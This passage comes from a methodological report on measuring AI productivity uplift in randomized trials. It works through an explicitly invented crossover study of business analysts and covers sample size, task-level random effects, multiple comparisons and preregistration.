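Comparing only the finished tasks gives a saving of 18%. Comparing medians gives 30%, because the abandoned task would have taken more than 90 minutes and the median without AI is 50 minutes however long it would have taken. Medians work here as long as people finish more than half of the tasks in each condition and don't give up early. If the programmer had abandoned the last task after ten minutes, the researcher would have to assume that it was a long one. Recording when and why people stop makes it easier to judge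 whether that assumption is reasonable.

Using a median doesn't help when a participant finishes no unassisted tasks, as happened with one programmer in METR's trial. Excluding that person's assisted tasks too means that participants are still compared only with themselves, but it drops someone who may gain a great deal from AI.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it costs |
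|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Refusals, withheld tasks and drop-out | Money, and the people who value AI most may still refuse |
| Shorter sessions | Refusals and drop-out | Realism, since only small tasks fit |
| Tasks set by the researcher | Withheld tasks | Participants' knowledge of their own projects |
| Assigning whole people | Withheld tasks | Precision, and more refusals from people who would get no AI at all |

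If 800 tasks take two hours each, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 raises the cost from $80,000 to $240,000. Even that may not be enough to recruit people who are reluctant to work without AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the choice was hypothetical and salaries had to be estimated. If the figure is roughly right, an offer that just compensates the median person would still be too low for half of the respondents, and AI probably helps that half most.

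A programmer who refuses to spend weeks without AI may agree to an afternoon without it, but short tasks may mostly measure delegation to AI.

When researchers set the tasks, participants can't withhold any, but they can still decline to join. METR's fixed-task pilot avoided such refusals by giving everyone AI. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes replacing the control group with estimates of how long each task takes without AI. Timing people with the latest AI on 50 tasks of about an hour would then cost roughly $10,000 for each new model. The estimates would have to be accurate. For example, the post estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter takes 80 hours to write without AI. If the true figure is 40, AI's advantage will look twice as large as it is.

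Assigning each person to a single condition is less burdensome for the control group if its members can keep working as usual. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 researchers, chosen at random from participants who had not yet adopted coding agents, received two months of Anthropic's agent Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

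Nobody in that trial had to give up AI, and the two groups worked in fairly similar ways. Of those given Claude Code, 42% used AI for analysis, against 35% of the control group, and the gaps for data cleaning and robustness checks were 9 and 11 percentage points. If the benefit comes from using AI for a step, an experiment with a 10-point gap in use needs about 100 times as many people as one with full compliance (1 ÷ 0.1²). The trial also left out people who had taken up coding agents on their own. When it started in March 2026, 20% of the quantitative social scientists surveyed used them regularly, and by October 40% did.

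## A three-part experiment worked through, from sample size to result

The study in this section and its data are invented. A researcher wants to know how much time business analysts save with an AI assistant, and recruits 48 analysts who write reports, handle data and program a little. Each analyst does six tasks: two memos (W1 and W2), two corrections to a program (P1 and P2) and two data analyses (D1 and D2). The researcher matched the tasks in each pair by how long they took in a pilot. Every analyst does one task of each pair with AI and the other without it.

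### Who does what with AI

With three pairs, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose which tasks an analyst does with AI. The researcher assigns a group of six people to each.

| Group | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W1, P1, D1 | W2, P2, D2 |
| 2 | W1, P1, D2 | W2, P2, D1 |
| 3 | W1, P2, D1 | W2, P1, D2 |
| 4 | W1, P2, D2 | W2, P1, D1 |
| 5 | W2, P1, D1 | W1, P2, D2 |
| 6 | W2, P1, D2 | W1, P2, D1 |
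| 7 | W2, P2, D1 | W1, P1, D2 |
| 8 | W2, P2, D2 | W1, P1, D1 |

So 24 people do each task with AI and 24 do it without. With eight groups, no two tasks are always done with AI by the same people. Groups 1 and 8 alone would counterbalance the tasks, but if group 1 happened to be faster, AI would seem to help more on W1, P1 and D1 than on the other three.

Each analyst works in two half-day sessions, one with AI and one without. In each group, three people have the AI session first and three have it second. Of each three, one starts with writing, one with programming and one with data analysis. That makes 48 different schedules, and a computer randomly assigns one to each of the 48 analysts.

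### The times

The table gives the average natural logarithm of the minutes taken. A log time of 3.80 is about 45 minutes, and 3.26 is about 26.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 3.80 | 3.26 | −0.54 |
| W2 | 3.74 | 3.36 | −0.38 |
| P1 | 4.02 | 3.70 | −0.32 |
| P2 | 3.96 | 3.86 | −0.10 |
| D1 | 3.88 | 3.66 | −0.22 |
| D2 | 3.82 | 3.94 | +0.12 |

For writing, the AI effect is the average of −0.54 and −0.38, or −0.46. Since e^−0.46 is 0.63, the analysts took 37% less time with AI. Each of the two figures compares different people, but averaging them cancels out those people's differences in speed, as in any crossover.

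As in the earlier examples, the difference between one person's two times has a standard deviation of 0.6. With 48 people, the standard error for one kind of work is 0.6 ÷ √48 = 0.087. The average over the three kinds of work has a standard error of 0.087 ÷ √3 = 0.05.

| | AI effect, log time | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −0.46 | −37% | −47% to −25% |
| Programming | −0.21 | −19% | −32% to −4% |
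| Data analysis | −0.05 | −5% | −20% to +13% |
| All six tasks | −0.24 | −21% | −29% to −13% |

These intervals account for the chance that other analysts would have been faster or slower, but not for the chance that other tasks would have given a different answer.

### A model with people and tasks

To include both, the researcher needs a model in which tasks vary as well as people. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out such models for psychology, where people typically respond to a set of words, faces or problems. The invented study closely resembles what they call the counterbalanced design, in which everyone does every item, but in only one condition. The model for the time that person i takes on task j is

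log(Tᵢⱼ) = α + β × AIᵢⱼ + pᵢ + tⱼ + bⱼ × AIᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

In words, a log time is the overall average, plus the average AI effect if AI was allowed, plus this person's slowness, plus this task's difficulty, plus the difference between AI's effect on this task and its average effect, plus chance.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Average log time over both conditions | 3.75 |
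| β | Average AI effect | −0.24 |
| pᵢ | How much slower person i is than average | Standard deviation 0.42 |
| tⱼ | How much longer task j takes than average | Standard deviation 0.17 |
| bⱼ | How far the AI effect on task j is from β | Standard deviation 0.2 |
| εᵢⱼ | Everything else | Standard deviation 0.42 |

AIᵢⱼ is +½ with AI and −½ without it. Judd and colleagues also centre the codes on zero, because with codes of 1 and 0 the terms for people and tasks would describe only the work done without AI. The lme4 package for the statistics language R fits the model in one line: `lmer(logtime ~ ai + (1 | person) + (1 + ai | task))`.

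Ana may have finished W1 quickly because AI suits her on that task or because she is especially good at it. Since nobody does a task twice, the model can't separate these effects and includes both in ε.

The value of 0.2 for b comes from the data. The six differences in the table of times have a standard deviation of 0.23. Chance differences between the people who did each task would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.13. Removing that variation leaves √(0.23² − 0.13²) ≈ 0.19, which rounds to 0.2.

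### Why six tasks are few

With P people and K tasks, the standard error of the average AI effect is

SE = √(τ² ÷ K + 4σ² ÷ (P × K))

where τ is the standard deviation of b and σ that of ε. This is Judd and colleagues' formula on the scale used here, without a term for AI helping some people more than others. For the invented study it gives √(0.04 ÷ 6 + 0.72 ÷ 288) = 0.096, almost twice the 0.05 that ignored differences between tasks. (If the AI effect also varied by 0.2 between people, the standard error would rise only to 0.100, because 48 people average most of that out.)

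Adding people shrinks only the second part of the formula, so the standard error can't fall below 0.2 ÷ √6 ≈ 0.08, however many take part.

| People | Different tasks | Tasks per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 | 6 | 0.096 |
| 480 | 6 | 6 | 0.083 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 6 | 0.082 |
| 48 | 24 | 6 | 0.065 |

In the last row, the researcher writes four packages of six tasks and gives each package to 12 people. Nobody works longer than before, and the result is more precise than with ten times as many participants. The design requires writing, piloting and grading 18 more tasks. Becker and colleagues' trial is the extreme case, with each of its 246 tasks done once, by one programmer. An ordinary regression on such data already counts the variation between tasks as part of the error.

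Psychologists began arguing about this in the 1960s, when Edmund Coleman objected that experiments on verbal behaviour had "little scientific point" if their conclusions held only for the words used in them. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) applies his objection to brain imaging. It gives two possible titles for the same imaginary paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. Westfall and colleagues sampled 100 imaging experiments and found that in 63 the researchers clearly meant to generalise beyond their materials. They knew of no imaging study that had analysed people and materials together in this way.

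Likewise, "AI saved time on W1 and W2" is a different claim from "AI saves time on memos", and treating the first as the second produces false positives. Suppose AI's effect averages zero across all the tasks an analyst might do but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2. An analysis that ignores this variation will report a significant effect in 31% of experiments like the invented one, instead of 5%. With 480 people it will do so in 71%, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of AI's effect on those six tasks. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that the error rate can be at least ten times the intended one in extreme cases.

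Six tasks provide very little information about how much tasks vary. From these data, τ could be anything from below 0.1 to above 0.5. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, a study of word recognition, used 24 words for each direction of translation, and the model that let effects vary by word still gave unstable estimates, so the study used a simpler one. With six tasks, software will often estimate τ as zero or fail to settle on a value.

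The researcher has three defensible options, and they give quite different answers.

| Analysis | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| These six tasks only | −29% to −13% | below 0.0001 |
| Tasks as a sample, with τ set to 0.2 | −35% to −5% | 0.012 |
| Tasks as a sample, using only the spread of the six differences | −38% to 0% | 0.05 |

The best compromise is probably to set τ in advance, from a pilot or earlier studies, and to show the result for other values too. With τ at 0.1, the interval runs from −31% to −11%, and with τ at 0.3, it runs from −39% to +2%.

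All three analyses treat the tasks as one pool, though the study chose two tasks from each of three kinds of work. A model with a separate AI effect for each kind would fit the design better, but it would have to estimate the variation between tasks from only three pairs of tasks.

### How many people

Sample size depends on the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect, the significance threshold, and power, which is the chance of reaching that threshold when the effect is real. With a threshold of 0.05, an estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach that point, the true effect must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 from zero. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, the number needed is proportional to 2.80², or 7.8.

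*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. That raises the cut-off to 2.81 and the total to 3.65, whose square is 13.3. The researcher therefore needs 13.3 ÷ 7.8 = 1.7 times as many people.

In the absence of earlier evidence, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The invented effect of −0.24 is 0.4 standard deviations of log time (0.24 ÷ 0.6). These are the numbers of people needed to detect it with 80% power:

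| Design | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, one task each | 198 | 334 |
| Invented design, conclusions about these six tasks | 17 | 28 |
| Invented design, conclusions about tasks like these | 179 | No number is enough |

In the last row, power at the stricter threshold can't exceed 55%, no matter how many people take part. Judd and colleagues show that power levels off in the same way in psychology experiments with few items. The researcher can reach 80% power with the original 48 people by writing 24 tasks instead of six.

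Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on what share of the effects researchers test are real. Suppose researchers run 100 studies, each with 80% power.

| Share of tested effects that are real | False among significant results, threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6% | 0.6% |
| One in ten | 36% | 5% |

The Center for Open Science's *We should redefine statistical significance* acknowledges that the larger samples mean fewer studies for the same money. *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free?* describes the dispute that followed. Daniel Lakens and colleagues expected fewer replications and more reliance on the participants who are easiest to recruit. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, who proposed the change, thought it would save more than it cost by preventing later work built on false findings.

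The case for a 0.005 threshold seems weak when testing whether a good model saves time on a routine memo, since few people would expect an effect of exactly zero. It's much stronger for surprising claims, such as that AI helps only left-handed programmers or that it slows experts down. Becker and colleagues' slowdown had a p-value of about 0.03, judging by its confidence interval, so it would count as suggestive evidence under the guidelines, which seems about right. The guidelines call for reporting exact p-values and grading the evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong, and they allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

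*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tested its protocol on volunteers, concludes that statistical power and hypothesis tests make no sense in such studies. It recommends a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't currently need a single yes or no. An employer buying licences does need to know roughly how much time AI saves, and an interval estimate answers that without a yes or no. Still, detailed observation can be a better use of effort than a larger sample. On D2, people with AI took 13% longer, and watching ten screen recordings would probably explain that better than recruiting another hundred analysts.

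### Finding out who gains more

The researcher may also want to know whether AI helps novices more than experts. Suppose half of the 48 analysts are novices, and the full study estimates the AI effect with a standard error of s.

1. Each subgroup has half the people, so the effect within it has a standard error of √2 × s.
2. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of √((√2 × s)² + (√2 × s)²) = √(4s²) = 2s.
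3. To bring 2s back down to s, the researcher must halve the standard error, which takes four times as many people.

Detecting a difference between novices and experts as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample, as the guidelines also say. Detecting a difference half that size, which is more realistic, takes 16 times the sample. In the invented study, s is 0.05 for the six tasks as given, so the difference has a standard error of 0.10. If AI saved novices 28% of their time and experts 14%, the difference in log time would be about 0.18, and the study would miss it more often than not.

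Each analyst does every kind of work, which makes the kinds easier to compare within this experiment. AI saved 37% of the time on writing and 5% on data analysis, a difference of 0.41 in log time with a standard error of 0.12. That is strong evidence about these four tasks. But there are only two tasks of each kind, and the effect of AI varies by 0.2 from task to task, so the standard error for writing and data analysis in general is 0.23. Two other memos and two other datasets could easily have shown no difference.

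### Several outcomes, and one average

The researcher also has quality scores from blind graders, with good grader agreement, in standard deviations.

| | Change in time | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | −37% | +0.30 |
| Programming | −19% | −0.05 |
| Data analysis | −5% | −0.40 |
| Average | −21% | −0.05 |

The last row, which shows AI saving a fifth of the time with no change in quality, describes only programming fairly well. With AI, the memos were better, while the analyses were noticeably worse and took about as long as without it.

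The average also weights the three kinds of work equally, but hardly anyone divides their time that way. Someone who spends 70% of their hours on data analysis, 20% on writing and 10% on programming would save about 13%. Someone who spends 70% on writing, 20% on data analysis and 10% on programming would save about 29%. A researcher who wants a single figure should weight it by the hours in a real job and report it alongside the three separate results.

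Separate results mean more tests and more chances of a false positive. Holm's method deals with this without being as strict as dividing the threshold by the number of tests every time. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 6, the second with 0.05 ÷ 5 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. These p-values concern the six tasks as given:

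| Result | p-value | Must be below | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, time | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Data analysis, quality | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Programming, time | 0.019 | 0.0125 | No |
| Writing, quality | 0.043 | Not tested | No |
| Data analysis, time | 0.57 | Not tested | No |
| Programming, quality | 0.73 | Not tested | No |

A 19% saving is still the best estimate, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the p-value alone. The method doesn't show that AI fails to speed up programming.

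### Registering the analysis

A researcher who wants a clear finding could now report the interval of −29% to −13%, the memos alone, or a subgroup that happened to do well. Each is a real result from the data, but the reader can't tell how many others the researcher looked at. *Big little lies*, a set of simulations of such practices, found that a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 substantially lowers the highest false-positive rates, but a researcher who keeps trying analyses can still produce false findings.

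Honest researchers also make different choices when they analyse the same data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large social science project in which other researchers re-analysed published data. They reached the same general conclusion as the original study in 74% of cases, but closely matched its numerical result in only 34%.

The remedy is to publish the plan in a public registry before the first session, with a date that nobody can alter. For the invented study, it might read:

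> Our main result will be the average change in time over six tasks, estimated with the model above, with the variation between tasks set at 0.2 in log time. We will also show the result for 0.1 and 0.3. Savings under 10% are too small to matter to the employers we have in mind. Our secondary results will be time and quality for each kind of work, corrected with Holm's method, and we will report all six whatever they show. We will make no exclusions after assignment, and we will count work still unfinished at the time limit as taking the full limit. We will treat differences by skill as exploratory and make no claims of significance about them.

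The researcher can still depart from the plan, for example if a server fails halfway through. Under the guidelines, the researcher should note each change and the reason for it, and report both versions of the main result if it changes.

The third line of the plan will shrink the measured saving if more people run out of time without AI, but the researcher accepts that to have a rule that no one can change to suit the result.

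### The guidelines, and a sentence for the result

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, is the most complete attempt so far at a common standard for these experiments. It groups 33 guidelines under five principles. Four are the kinds of validity introduced at the start of this report, and the fifth is transparency, meaning whether others can see, repeat and check what the researchers did. Each guideline includes steps, reasons and the phase of the study it belongs to, so designers can use the list as a checklist and reviewers can use it to find gaps.

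The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the list improves research, and it asks for expert review and pilots before anyone relies on it. It also accepts that some teams will find the full list hard to meet, but it offers no lighter version, arguing that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That reasoning holds, but a team with money for 48 participants still has to decide what to do first.

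The invented study would do well on registration, matching interfaces and blind grading, but badly on sample size. Its power for conclusions about tasks in general is only 38% at the 0.005 threshold. The guideline on sample size wouldn't show how to fix this, because it covers the number of participants but not the number of tasks. The paper lists measuring programming ability with a single coding task as a threat to validity, but only as a measurement problem. Anyone using the checklist should add a line on how many tasks the power calculation assumes.

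The paper's template for reporting a result, filled in for the invented study, reads:

> Over two half-day sessions, 48 business analysts did short writing, programming and data analysis tasks. Being allowed to use one named chatbot reduced time to submission by an estimated 21% (95% interval 5% to 35%), compared with the same analysts using web search without AI answers. The interval depends on the assumption that the AI effect varies by 0.2 in log time between tasks. Claims about longer tasks, other occupations or later models need more evidence.

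Right after it, the researcher should add that the saving was 37% for writing, 19% for programming and 5% for data analysis, and that the quality of the data analyses fell by 0.4 standard deviations.
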